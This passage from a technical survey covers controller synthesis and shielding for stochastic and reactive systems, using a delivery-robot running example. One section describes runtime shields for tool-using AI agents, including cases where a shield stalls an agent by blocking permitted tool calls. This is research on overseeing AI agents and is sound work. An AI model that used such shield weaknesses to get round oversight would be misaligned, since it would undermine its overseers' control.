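where Apre(Z, Y) contains Cpre(Y) and also every random state whose outcomes all lie in Z, with at least one in Y. The random state only needs a chance of progress, provided that the other outcomes leave the robot able to try again.

Suppose the shortcut is now random too, and can lead to the goal or the pit. In the first pass, Z contains every state. G joins Y, followed by the crossing, J and D. The shortcut S also joins, because one of its outcomes is G and the other is still in Z. The trap and the pit never join, so the algorithm removes them from Z before the second pass. S then drops out, because one of its outcomes is the pit, which is no longer in Z. The algorithm stops with {D, J, G}.

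### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

This calculation does not use the value 0.2. If the door opened with probability 0.001, the robot would need 1,000 tries on average, but it would still deliver almost surely. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) states the general result that, for reachability, safety and parity conditions, the almost-sure winning region depends only on which transitions have positive probability. Parity conditions can express any temporal-logic formula once the model includes enough memory.

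The proof uses end components, which are sets of states that the controller can stay inside forever while still being able to get from any state to any other. Every run almost surely settles in one. Inside it, the controller can almost surely visit every state infinitely often, so its best chance of meeting a parity condition is either 0 or 1. For the robot's task, the chance is 1 in {D, J, G} and 0 in {T} and {P}. The last step is to find the states from which the controller can reach a component where this chance is 1, with probability 1. According to *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011), an almost-sure strategy for these conditions needs no memory beyond the current state.

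The result assumes finitely many states with fixed probabilities. If the door instead wears out and opens on the nth try with probability 1/(n + 1)², each try still has a chance of success, but the robot waits forever with probability ¾ × 8⁄9 × 15⁄16 × … = ½. The result also assumes that the controller can see the state, since some almost-sure problems with hidden states are undecidable.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) considers models that give only an interval for each probability. At every step, the environment picks the values within the intervals that are worst for the controller. If the door opens with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 on each try, the robot is still waiting after n tries with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so it delivers almost surely. If the interval runs from 0 to 0.3, the environment can pick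 0 every time, and the door may never open, just as when the environment is hostile.

Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if every possible transition has a probability lower bound above zero. For stable models, the almost-sure analysis is the same as for an ordinary MDP, and the best chance of completing a task equals the best chance of reaching a state from which success is almost sure. Neither holds in general for unstable models. In one of their examples, the controller can win with probability 2/3 but can guarantee reaching such a state with probability only 1/3. This is because the environment can keep the controller out of those states forever, but only by letting it win.

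### Thresholds for tasks that never end

Suppose the shortcut now leads to the pit on 1% of trips and to the goal on the rest. A designer might accept that risk, because a round trip takes three steps through the shortcut and an average of seven through the door.

| Trips through the shortcut | Probability of avoiding the pit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |
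| endless | 0 |

A robot that always takes the shortcut almost surely ends up in the pit. If the designer requires the robot to complete the endless task with probability at least 0.9, the robot can take the shortcut at most ten times and must use the door on every later trip. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the limit to 68 trips. No threshold above zero allows the robot to run the same risk on every trip.

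A threshold of 0.99 for each delivery, by contrast, permits the shortcut every time. The designer must therefore specify whether a threshold applies to one delivery or to the whole run. For a million deliveries to all succeed with probability 0.99, the risk of failure per delivery must be about one in 100 million.

### The reach-avoid probability

For a single delivery, the reach-avoid probability of a state is the probability that a run from it reaches the target in finitely many steps without touching the hazard first. Unlike the earlier value functions, which measured margins, this one gives a chance of success. The best value that any policy can achieve satisfies the Bellman equation

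V(s) = 1 in the target, V(s) = 0 in the hazard, and otherwise V(s) = max over u of Σ P(s′ | s, u) · V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, u) is the probability that action u leads from s to s′. As before, the smallest solution is the right one. It gives the trap the value 0, the dock and the junction the value 1, and the shortcut the value 0.99.

With a deadline, the best action also depends on the time left. From the dock with two steps left, the robot should take the shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.99. With five steps left, it should go to the junction and try the door once. If the door is shut, it still has time to go back and take the shortcut, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.992.

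### Certificates for low-cost policies

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, look for the minimum-cost policy whose reach-avoid probability is at least p. They define a reach-avoid probability certificate as a function that never exceeds the policy's true reach-avoid probability. Multiplying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation by a discount factor γ outside the target and the hazard gives one such certificate. Success after k steps then counts as γᵏ instead of 1, so the result is a lower bound. For the robot trying to cross at J, the true probability is 1, and the bound is 0.95 with γ = 0.99 and 0.64 with γ = 0.9.

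A program learns little from this equation until it happens to reach the target. Pan and colleagues therefore use margins that also vary away from the target:

V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), γ · average of V(next) } }.

This equation replaces the best action and the worst disturbance in the discounted equation of Li, Lee and colleagues with an average. Here q is −M in the hazard and M elsewhere, and r is M in the target and negative elsewhere, for some constant M > 0. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever V(s) is positive, the policy succeeds with probability at least V(s)/M. This bound is guaranteed only when V is the exact solution.

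Their algorithm, RAPCPO, trains neural networks. Because discounting makes distant states look worse than they are, it divides V(s)/M by the average of γᵏ over successful runs instead of using the bound directly. Pan and colleagues say that this corrected estimate is not a certified bound. Where the estimate is at least p, the algorithm tries to reduce the cost without lowering the chance of success. Elsewhere, it only tries to raise that chance. They prove that when training on finite models, under suitable conditions, the policy almost surely converges in the limit to a local optimum of this substitute objective, but this does not imply that the final policy meets the threshold.

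The success rates are therefore empirical. With p = 0.5 and 10% random noise in the actions, RAPCPO reached the goal safely in 94% of runs with a simulated hopping robot and 80% with a two-legged runner. With the simpler discounted equation and the same amount of training, the rates were 32% and 44%. RAPCPO's average cost was 43 on both tasks, compared with 65 and 71 for RC-PPO, which was designed for systems without randomness.

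The threshold also affected whether the policy made progress. With p = 0, the hopping robot saved energy by barely moving and rarely reached the goal. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little gain.

### Turning the probability into a sum of rewards

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, but reach-avoid success depends on whether the target comes before the hazard. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, convert the problem in three steps:

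1. Add the time left to the state.
2. Freeze the run as soon as it enters the target or the hazard.
3. When the time runs out, pay a reward of 1 if the run is in the target and 0 otherwise.

A frozen run ends in the target exactly when it got there in time without touching the hazard. For any policy, the expected total reward therefore equals the reach-avoid probability. The equality is exact for systems with discrete steps and a finite deadline. It needs no discounting, so distant states keep their full value.

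For continuous time, Hoshino and Nakahira prove that the learning problem's value converges to the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation as the time step shrinks to zero, provided that the noise acts in every direction and the edge of the target is smoothed. They also bound the error of a learned value function by how much it violates the equation and its boundary conditions, but the bound contains a constant that they do not calculate.

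Their training method starts with ordinary reinforcement learning and gradually adds penalties for violating the equation. They first tested it on a point that must reach a target on a line, where the exact answer is known. A method that fitted the value function to the equation alone failed in six of ten training runs, and the new method failed in none. The failed runs violated the equation no more than the successful ones at the sampled points, so a small measured violation does not show that the learned probability is right.

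The second test was a drifting car with eight state variables, including the time left. Measured against success rates in simulation, the learned probability had a mean squared error of 0.0657 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0586 with the new method. The new method's typical error was therefore still about 0.24, which is too large to check whether the probability meets a threshold such as 0.9.

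### Shields for uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for models that give only sets of possible values for the transition probabilities. The shield must keep the probability of violating a safety formula within a given limit for every choice of probabilities from these sets.

The shield keeps a budget, which is the probability of violation it can still allow. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the shortcut leads to the pit with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02. In the worst case, each trip has a 0.02 probability of ending in the pit, so a budget of y becomes (y − 0.02)/0.98 if the robot survives. After five trips, about 0.0043 is left, which is less than the 0.02 needed for a sixth. But the shield restricts the probabilities of the policy's actions, so it can still let the robot take the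 shortcut with probability 0.0043/0.02, or about 0.22.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield realizable if a policy that has obeyed it so far always has a permitted way to continue, whatever probabilities the environment picks. Their theorem requires:

- a finite model that keeps everything relevant to safety, even if the full system has infinitely many states
- a function β on the states of this model, combined with the memory that the formula needs, that is 1 wherever a violation has occurred and elsewhere is at least as large as its own worst-case average after the best action
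- a value of β at the start that is no larger than the permitted probability of violation

The second condition makes β an upper bound on the risk that the controller cannot avoid. Under these conditions, every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety threshold.

If the probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate the sets from samples, and the guarantee then holds with the same confidence as the estimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments, with a confidence level of 0.95 and from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the sets were sometimes so large that no shield could meet the threshold. The shields they could build met it in the tests, whereas shields based on single estimates of the probabilities often failed with small and medium sample sizes. Each satisfaction rate came from only 15 test runs, averaged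 over three random seeds.

Samples can show that a transition is possible but not that it is impossible. If the robot takes the shortcut 1,000 times without falling, a 95% confidence interval for the pit's probability still runs from 0 to about 0.0037. To rule out the pit, the designer has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for every possible one. Seeing the door open once puts the lower end of its interval above zero. If the door's probability is fixed and the interval contains it, the robot can then deliver almost surely. The shield does not make it deliver, because the shield's specification covers only safety.

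## Which joint guarantees can be computed, and at what cost

How hard it is to find a controller depends on the requirement, what the controller can observe and how much the designer knows about the system. The table lists cases from the easiest to the impossible. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs.

| Problem | Cost | Why |
|---|---|---|
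| Safety or reach-avoid game | linear in the number of moves | the search examines each move once |
| Game with one recurring goal | polynomial | a linear search runs at most once per state |
| Best success probability in a fully observed MDP | polynomial | a linear program with one variable per state gives the answer |
| Parity game | quasi-polynomial | the exponent grows with the logarithm of the number of colors |
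| Game with hidden states | exponential | the controller has to track every set of states it might be in |
| Synthesis from full temporal logic | doubly exponential | the controller may have to remember a set of exponentially many items |
| Several controllers with different information | undecidable | their ignorance of each other can encode any computation |
| Best success probability with hidden states | undecidable | a probability can store a history of any length |
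| Endless task in an unknown system | no fixed number of samples is enough | an arbitrarily rare event can decide the outcome |

### Finite games with full information

A recurring goal takes more computation than a single delivery because the reach-avoid search must run again each time the outer loop removes states. Every run except the last removes at least one state, so solving a game with N states and T moves takes at most about NT steps. GR(1) games can also be solved in time polynomial in the number of states.

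In a parity game, each state has a number, usually called its color, and the controller wins if the smallest color that recurs forever is even. The robot's condition GF *open* → GF *goal* becomes a parity condition with color 0 at G, color 1 at every other state where the door is open, and color 2 elsewhere. If the robot keeps delivering, the smallest recurring color is 0 and the robot wins. If deliveries stop while the door keeps opening, it is 1 and the robot loses. If the door eventually stays shut, it is 2 and the robot wins.

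The direct algorithm nests one loop per color, so with d colors its running time grows roughly like Nᵈ. In 2017, Calude and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm whose exponent grows only like log d. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for stochastic games as well.

These bounds all refer to the size of the graph, which doubles with each added Boolean variable, so even a linear-time search can be infeasible.

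### Where the two exponentials come from

For full temporal logic, the classical method translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, a machine that reads the trace and outputs colors, and then solves a parity game. The translation causes the method's doubly exponential blowup, and Ehlers and Khalimov note that it is usually the bottleneck.

Suppose customers place orders under n-bit codes. Later a customer shows the robot a code, and the robot must immediately switch on a green light if someone has ordered under that code and a red light otherwise. A formula of length about n² can express this by comparing codes bit by bit.

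A nondeterministic automaton can check a trace by guessing in advance which code the customer will show and storing only that code. It needs about 2ⁿ states, one for each possible code, which is the first exponential. In general, each state records which parts of the formula still have to come true.

A controller has to answer correctly whichever code the customer shows, so it must remember the whole set of codes used so far. If its memory were the same after two different sets, a customer could show a code that belongs to only one of them, and the robot would switch on the wrong light in one of the two cases. For n-bit codes there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, which is already 256 for 3-bit codes.

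The total running time remains doubly exponential in the length of the formula even after solving the parity game, because the number of colors is only singly exponential in that length.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic is complete for doubly exponential time. This means that an algorithm can solve it within that time, and every problem solvable within that time reduces to it. Every synthesis algorithm therefore needs doubly exponential time on some formulas.

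Many practical formulas are much easier than the worst case. Bounded synthesis, for example, limits the number of states in the controller or its longest response time, and Ehlers and Khalimov write that it works well when small bounds suffice. The reasoning models' success on competition benchmarks also shows how much easier typical problems can be.

### One controller that cannot see everything

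Suppose the delivery robot's position sensor fails, and the robot knows only that it is at D or J. It can recover by choosing "go to the dock", which leads to D from either place. An algorithm can find this plan by treating the set {D, J} as a single state of a larger game, where "go to the dock" leads to the set {D}. A strategy in the larger game has to work from every state in the current set.

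A graph with N states has 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so the robot's six places give 63 sets, and forty places would give about a trillion. John Reif proved in 1984 that solving such games requires exponential time in the worst case.

Kupferman and Vardi showed in 1997 that synthesis for full temporal logic remains complete for doubly exponential time when information is hidden from a single controller. The construction that tracks sets of automaton states can also track the controller's uncertainty.

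### Several controllers

Synthesis for two controllers can be undecidable. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, for every temporal-logic specification, whether two controllers can meet it when each receives a different part of the input and they cannot communicate (recounted in Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*).

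The proof uses the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. The environment sends each controller separate requests to print the next configuration (a complete snapshot of memory) of a given machine. If both controllers have received the same number of requests, the specification requires their printouts to match. If one is a request ahead, its printout must follow from the other's by one step of the machine. Neither controller can observe how many requests the other has received, so they can guarantee the specification only by printing the machine's true run. If the specification also requires the run to halt, suitable controllers exist exactly when the machine halts.

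A single controller that saw all the requests could cheat by printing whatever passed the comparison currently under way.

Distributed synthesis is decidable if the controllers can be ranked by how much they know. In a pipeline, only the first controller receives outside input and each one sends messages to the next, so an algorithm can eliminate the controllers one at a time. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) reports Finkbeiner and Schewe's result that synthesis is decidable exactly when the architecture has no information fork, a pair of controllers that each receive information hidden from the other.

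Synthesis is harder when every controller must run the same program, as in a fleet of identical robots. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that the problem can then be undecidable even without a fork.

Bounded synthesis applies to any architecture. If finite-state controllers exist, it finds them once the bound is large enough, but if none exist, it may search forever.

Synthesis can remain undecidable even when the controllers share everything they know. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) studies a model in which all the processes can interact with the environment. Its algorithm takes exponential time for one server whose clients do not communicate with each other, and k-fold exponential time for tree-shaped architectures of depth k. A 2022 result showed that the general problem is undecidable in related models where processes exchange their full histories whenever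 they synchronize.

Bollig and colleagues consider two controllers that send each other their complete histories in every round over unreliable links. At least one of the two messages arrives in each round. Synthesis is still undecidable, because a controller may be unable to determine whether its latest message arrived.

Each round has three outcomes (either message arrives alone, or both do), so r rounds have 3ʳ delivery patterns. These patterns form a chain in which at least one of the two controllers cannot tell any two neighboring patterns apart. The chain grows without limit as rounds are added, and the proof uses it to store the counters of a simulated computer.

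Bollig and colleagues prove that if a finite automaton can describe which patterns of message delivery may occur, synthesis is decidable exactly when the controllers can repeatedly agree on a common value within a fixed number of rounds. For two delivery robots, a radio link that guarantees only that some message always arrives is therefore not enough to make synthesis decidable.

### Random systems, observed and hidden

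For a fully observed MDP with a parity condition, the maximum probability of success equals the maximum probability of reaching the almost-sure winning region. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) notes that graph algorithms find this region in less than quadratic time. A linear program can then compute that probability.

Linear programs have long been solvable in polynomial time, but the bound on the number of arithmetic operations depended on how many digits the input numbers had. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has removed this dependence. For a temporal-logic task, the MDP must also include the automaton's states, so the amount of computation can still grow very quickly with the length of the formula.

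If the controller cannot see the state, the model is a partially observed MDP. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches the goal with probability above a given threshold, such as 0.5. The controller must act on its belief, the probability of each state given what it has observed. Each action can add another digit to one of these probabilities, so a single number can encode an arbitrarily long history. An algorithm that searches ever longer plans has no general rule for when to stop.

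A fixed deadline makes the question decidable, because only finitely many histories need to be checked. An algorithm can also decide whether the controller can reach the goal with probability 1. It needs to track only which states are possible, not their exact probabilities.

### Continuous and hybrid systems

To apply a game algorithm to a continuous system, a designer can divide the state space into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state. For each action, this abstraction must include a move to every cell that the real system could reach from some point in the current cell under some disturbance. The environment picks which of these moves occurs. If the controller can win the abstract game, the real controller can follow the same strategy by checking which cell the system is in. The abstraction can certify both safety and progress, provided it also accounts for hazards between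 steps.

A loss in the abstract game does not prove that the task is impossible for the real system. Suppose a robot has to reach the last metre of a 3-metre track, and each move takes it half a metre forward. It always arrives within four moves. If the abstraction divides the track into three one-metre cells, a move from the first cell may end in the same cell (from 0.2 to 0.7) or in the next one (from 0.8 to 1.3). The environment can choose the same cell every time, so the controller loses the abstract game, even though the real robot always leaves the cell within two moves.

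Cells of half a metre or less fix the problem, because every move then leaves the current cell. A designer who gets a negative answer can therefore try a finer grid, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. To prove that no controller exists, the designer needs an approximation that overestimates what a controller can do, like the upper bounds of Tabbara and colleagues. For hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, even reachability is undecidable in general, so no method of refining the cells can always determine whether a controller exists.

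Chen, Li and Yin (2025) point out in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that finite abstractions are guaranteed to exist only for systems with favorable properties, such as incremental stability. In an incrementally stable system, two runs with the same inputs move closer together over time, so the error from rounding a position to its cell does not build up. So if synthesis fails on a close enough abstraction, that rules out controllers that use the same inputs and succeed with some margin.

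Chen and colleagues avoid abstraction by solving a chain of reach-avoid problems backwards from the last target. If the targets have a fixed order and a deadline, the result is exact even with disturbances. For general temporal-logic tasks, they show only that the method is sound, meaning that any controller it produces is correct, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

### Learning in an unknown system

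All these methods need a model. A reinforcement learning program has only samples, and the usual standard for its guarantees is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program must return a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may otherwise depend only on the task.

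*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a temporal-logic task is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Deliver within 100 steps" is learnable, but "never enter the pit", "eventually deliver" and "deliver infinitely often" are not.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a two-state example. In delivery-robot terms, the states are the dock and the pit. The robot can wait at the dock on either of two pads. One is sound, and the other gives way with probability p at each step, dropping the robot into the pit. The task is to stay out of the pit forever. The robot succeeds with probability 1 if it always uses the sound pad, but with probability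 0 if it always uses the other, for any p > 0.

The robot cannot tell the pads apart until it sees a fall. If p is one in a million, a robot that tries the bad pad 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing one. For any number of samples fixed in advance, there is a p small enough that the robot will almost certainly miss the danger.

Yang and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to derive a lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 230 samples if p is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. They tested several published learning algorithms and found that the number of samples needed rose sharply as p fell.

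A deadline removes the problem because rare events hardly matter over a limited number of steps. Over 100 steps, a pad that gives way with probability one in a million per step causes a fall with probability at most 1 in 10,000, so choosing it adds almost no risk.

Extra knowledge about the system can also help:

- **The smallest possible transition probability.** If every transition that can happen has probability at least 0.01, a bad pad would survive 1,000 tries with probability of only about 0.00004.
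- **The recurrence time.** Perez and colleagues define this as the number of steps after which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state in some inescapable group twice. It tells the program how long to watch a run before the run's long-term behavior becomes visible.
- **Which transitions are possible.** This is enough for almost-sure tasks.

The algorithm of Perez and colleagues takes the recurrence time as an input and initially assumes that any action it hasn't tested enough is certain to succeed. The policy that looks best therefore keeps trying such actions until the algorithm has enough data on everything it is likely to encounter. The number of samples is polynomial in the problem's parameters, including the recurrence time.

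A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time, but it can be very loose. With six states, a smallest probability of 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 560,000 steps.

Palasamudram and colleagues instead have the program try successively smaller values for the minimum transition probability. At stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it also tightens ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is one in a million, the assumption holds from stage 20 onwards. They prove that, with probability 1, the program eventually produces only optimal policies. But the program cannot detect when it has reached that point, so a designer who stops it after finitely many samples still has no guarantee.

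### Lower bounds after October 2026

Some published bounds on the computational complexity of synthesis assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) or its strong form (SETH). ETH was the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted both hypotheses in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation of ETH.

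These hypotheses had supported fine-grained lower bounds, which distinguish, for example, linear from quadratic time. In 2016, Chatterjee and colleagues used SETH to argue that a basic algorithm for games with several recurring goals was the best possible on certain sparse graphs. That argument no longer works, but its conclusion may still be true because, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of the hypotheses does not make their implications false.

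The completeness result for full temporal logic and the undecidability results still stand because they do not depend on either hypothesis. The refutation also has no immediate effect on synthesis tools that use SAT solvers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

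## Keeping a goal attainable without ever attaining it

A shield supervises another policy, called the nominal policy, and changes only the actions that would break a specification. The nominal policy is often trained for reward and may not pursue the goal at all. Whether the system makes progress then depends on which actions the shield allows.

### Safety shields

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues presented the classic safety shield, which is derived from a safety game between the system and a coarse model of its environment. In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in its winning region whatever the environment does next.

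The water tank holds 100 litres, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second, and there may be no outflow, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties, neither of which concerns the goal. First, as long as the environment fits the model, the shielded system never violates the safety specification and always has at least one allowed action. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

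For the delivery robot, the shield against the pit therefore still lets the policy move from the junction J into the trap T.

The shield can even stall a policy that aims to deliver. In one version, the designer fixes in advance which safe action replaces a blocked one, and may choose any safe action. Suppose the nominal policy always picks the shortcut S, and the fixed replacement at the dock D is "stay". The shield then blocks the shortcut at every step and keeps the robot at the dock forever. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy output a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. If the policy ranks the junction second, the robot goes there.

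Their experiments covered two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, so the shields did not prevent progress in these tasks, but the progress came from the learners' rewards. In the larger grid world, the only learner to find the best path was one that submitted a ranking of three actions and was not penalized for blocked ones.

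A designer who asks only for safety can also get a shield that allows nothing useful. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) certifies shields for AI agents that act by calling software tools. A shield that permits only the action "halt" always qualifies, and the paper calls it "safe and useless". Its algorithm therefore starts with every action allowed and forbids one at a time until the risk is within the limit. It weights each action by how often a goal-directed reference policy uses it, so it first forbids risky actions that the task does not need. If it minimized the number of forbidden actions instead, it would often make the starting state safe by blocking every way out of it.

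### Shields that stay inside the winning region

A shield can use the winning region of the full task instead of the safe set. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, compute this region from a GR(1) specification and allow every action that obeys the safety rules and keeps the system inside it. If the door is open infinitely often, the delivery robot's winning region is {D, J, G}. The two shields differ on one move:

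| Move | Safety shield | Winning-region shield |
|---|---|---|
| D to D (wait) | allowed | allowed |
| D to J | allowed | allowed |
| D to S | blocked | blocked |
| J to D | allowed | allowed |
| J to T | allowed | blocked |
| J, try to cross | allowed | allowed |

The winning-region shield is liveness-preserving, meaning the goal stays attainable at every step. A liveness-enforcing shield guarantees that the system attains the goal, whatever the nominal policy does. The winning-region shield does not guarantee this, because it never blocks a policy that waits at the dock forever or goes back and forth between the dock and the junction.

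Georgescu and colleagues state that, as long as the environment behaves as assumed, the shield always leaves at least one action available, and some strategy can still meet every recurring goal from each state the system visits. They add that the shield does not enforce those goals.

The shield preserves only what the specification requires. If locking the door makes the assumption fail, the shield allows the robot to lock it, because the locked dock is in the GR(1) winning region. To keep deliveries attainable, the designer must first rewrite the assumption so that a locked door satisfies it.

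The same idea appears in work on agents with a limited resource, such as a battery, and incomplete information. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022) defines a trap as a situation from which no policy can reach the goal almost surely without risking running out of the resource. Its shields keep the agent from running out and from entering traps, and they are meant to allow everything else. An agent that travels between two charging stations forever neither runs out nor enters a trap, so such a shield would let it continue.

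### Why the gap is general

On a finite graph, a winning-region shield enforces a recurring goal exactly when removing the goal states from the winning region leaves no cycles, apart from those in which the environment breaks its assumptions. If any other cycle remains, a policy can follow it forever without the shield intervening. Otherwise, every infinite run that stays inside the region and satisfies the assumptions must keep returning to the goal. The delivery robot's shield does not enforce its goal because two such cycles remain, D to D and D to J to D.

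Removing those two cycles would enforce deliveries, but it would also forbid a robot from waiting at the dock even once. A designer could instead allow up to ten waits per delivery, or a thousand. Any such limit enforces deliveries, but a larger one always permits more policies, so there is no most permissive limit. A shield that permitted every finite number of waits, with no fixed limit, would also permit waiting forever. Safety does have a most permissive shield, which allows every action that stays in the safe set. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as one reason shielding research has focused on safety, and uses strategy templates to enforce progress as well.

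The gap also follows from how the task splits into safety and liveness. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) defines a liveness objective as one that every finite path in the graph can be extended, within the graph, to satisfy. Once the shield has removed the moves to S and T, the delivery task meets this definition, so a shield that blocks only irreparable mistakes has nothing left to block.

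A robot can keep moving and still fail to reach its goals. In an example from Avni and colleagues, an office robot has to serve coffee at one place and visit another, with two locations t₁ and t₂ between them. One policy always takes the shortest path to the first goal, and another always takes the shortest path to the second. If the two policies take turns choosing the next step, a robot that starts at t₂ moves to t₁, back to t₂, and so on forever. Every step brings it closer to one of the goals and keeps both attainable, but it reaches neither. In this example, choosing the policy at random at each step is enough to make the robot almost surely visit both places.

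However, random turns do not help with every pair of policies. Avni and colleagues construct a policy that waits next to its goal and enters it only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Alone, this policy reaches its goal infinitely often, but if another policy keeps moving the robot away at random times, the chance of being in the right place at the right step shrinks so fast that the visits may stop. They prove that random turns work for recurring goals if all the policies have finite memory and every place in the graph is reachable from every other.

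Shields for AI agents show both kinds of failure. *MENTOR* (2026) reports that the most common problem with other shields was stalling, in which the shield blocks a tool call without suggesting an alternative and the agent keeps trying blocked calls until its budget runs out. In one task, the rules required an agent to book an economy flight. A shield called AgentSpec blocked its request for business class in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight, although the goal was attainable because economy was still permitted. Another shield, DynaGuard, blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly judged that the agent had to ask the user for confirmation first. The agent had no way around these blocks, so the shield had made the goal unattainable.

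### When every action has the best value

Value functions leave the same gap, even without a shield. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, by So and colleagues, demonstrates this with two states, 0 and 1. At each step the controller chooses the next state, and its task is to reach state 1 eventually. A run scores 1 if it reaches state 1 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the system is in state 0. If the controller picks 1, it succeeds immediately. If it picks 0, it can still pick 1 at the next step, so the best achievable score is still 1 and both actions have the highest possible value. A policy that always maximizes the value may therefore pick 0 every time and score 0, even though the value was 1 at every step.

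The values in this example are exact, so better training would not help. The value of an action is calculated as if the controller will act optimally afterwards, but at every step the policy picks an action whose value depends on a later choice that it never makes.

Discounting breaks the tie by making later arrivals worth less, but for a distant goal the difference can be smaller than the error in a learned value function.

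Li and colleagues warn that, in continuous time, a controller following the gradient of their discounted reach-avoid value function is not guaranteed to reach the target in finite time. The value shows that the system can reach the target at some time, but the system could move around freely before then.

### Forcing completion with a witness time

So and colleagues break the tie by keeping track of time. Consider the task "*q* until *r*", where *q* and *r* are conditions with margins. A trace is scored as in the reach-avoid payoff, by finding the worst margin for each possible arrival time and taking the best of these. The witness time of a trace is the first arrival time that gives this score. The optimal witness time is the smallest witness time among traces with the best possible score, so it is the earliest time at which the controller can achieve that score.

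The policy sets a timer to the optimal witness time and reduces it by one each step. It then picks the action with the highest value for the task "*q* until *r*, before the timer runs out". In the two-state example, the timer starts at 1. Picking state 1 succeeds in time, while picking state 0 uses up the only step, so the two actions no longer have the same value.

For the delivery robot, suppose the door is always open, since the results of So and colleagues apply to a controller that acts alone and knows the outcome of each action. From the dock, the optimal witness time is 2. After moving to the junction, the robot has one step left, which is enough to cross. If it stays at the dock, it also has one step left but needs two. The timer serves the same purpose as the layer numbers in the backward search, but it also works for scores that measure margins.

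So and colleagues prove that the policy achieves the best possible score from any history. The main step is to show that the optimal witness time, which sets the deadline, does not change while the controller follows the policy. The proof assumes that the margins take only finitely many values, which rules out runs whose score improves forever without reaching its limit.

Another version needs no timer because it recomputes the optimal witness time from the current state alone. It achieves the same score but may take longer. In one example, the version with a timer finishes in two steps, while the version without one takes four and ends with a larger target margin. The larger margin does not improve the score, because a smaller hazard margin earlier in the run already limits it.

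A program can build the version without a timer while it computes the values. It solves the task for deadlines of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for each state it stores the best action from the first round in which the value reaches its final level. Li and colleagues use a similar method in continuous time, and theirs also works against a worst-case disturbance. Their controller finds the shortest deadline it can meet from the current state and steers to meet it, so it needs a stored value function for every intermediate deadline. Strong discounting can make the solver stop before it has computed enough of these functions. In one example, some starting points needed 50 time steps, but with a discount rate of 100 the solver stopped after six because the values had almost stopped changing.

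A recurring goal requires infinitely many arrivals. So and colleagues use the identity

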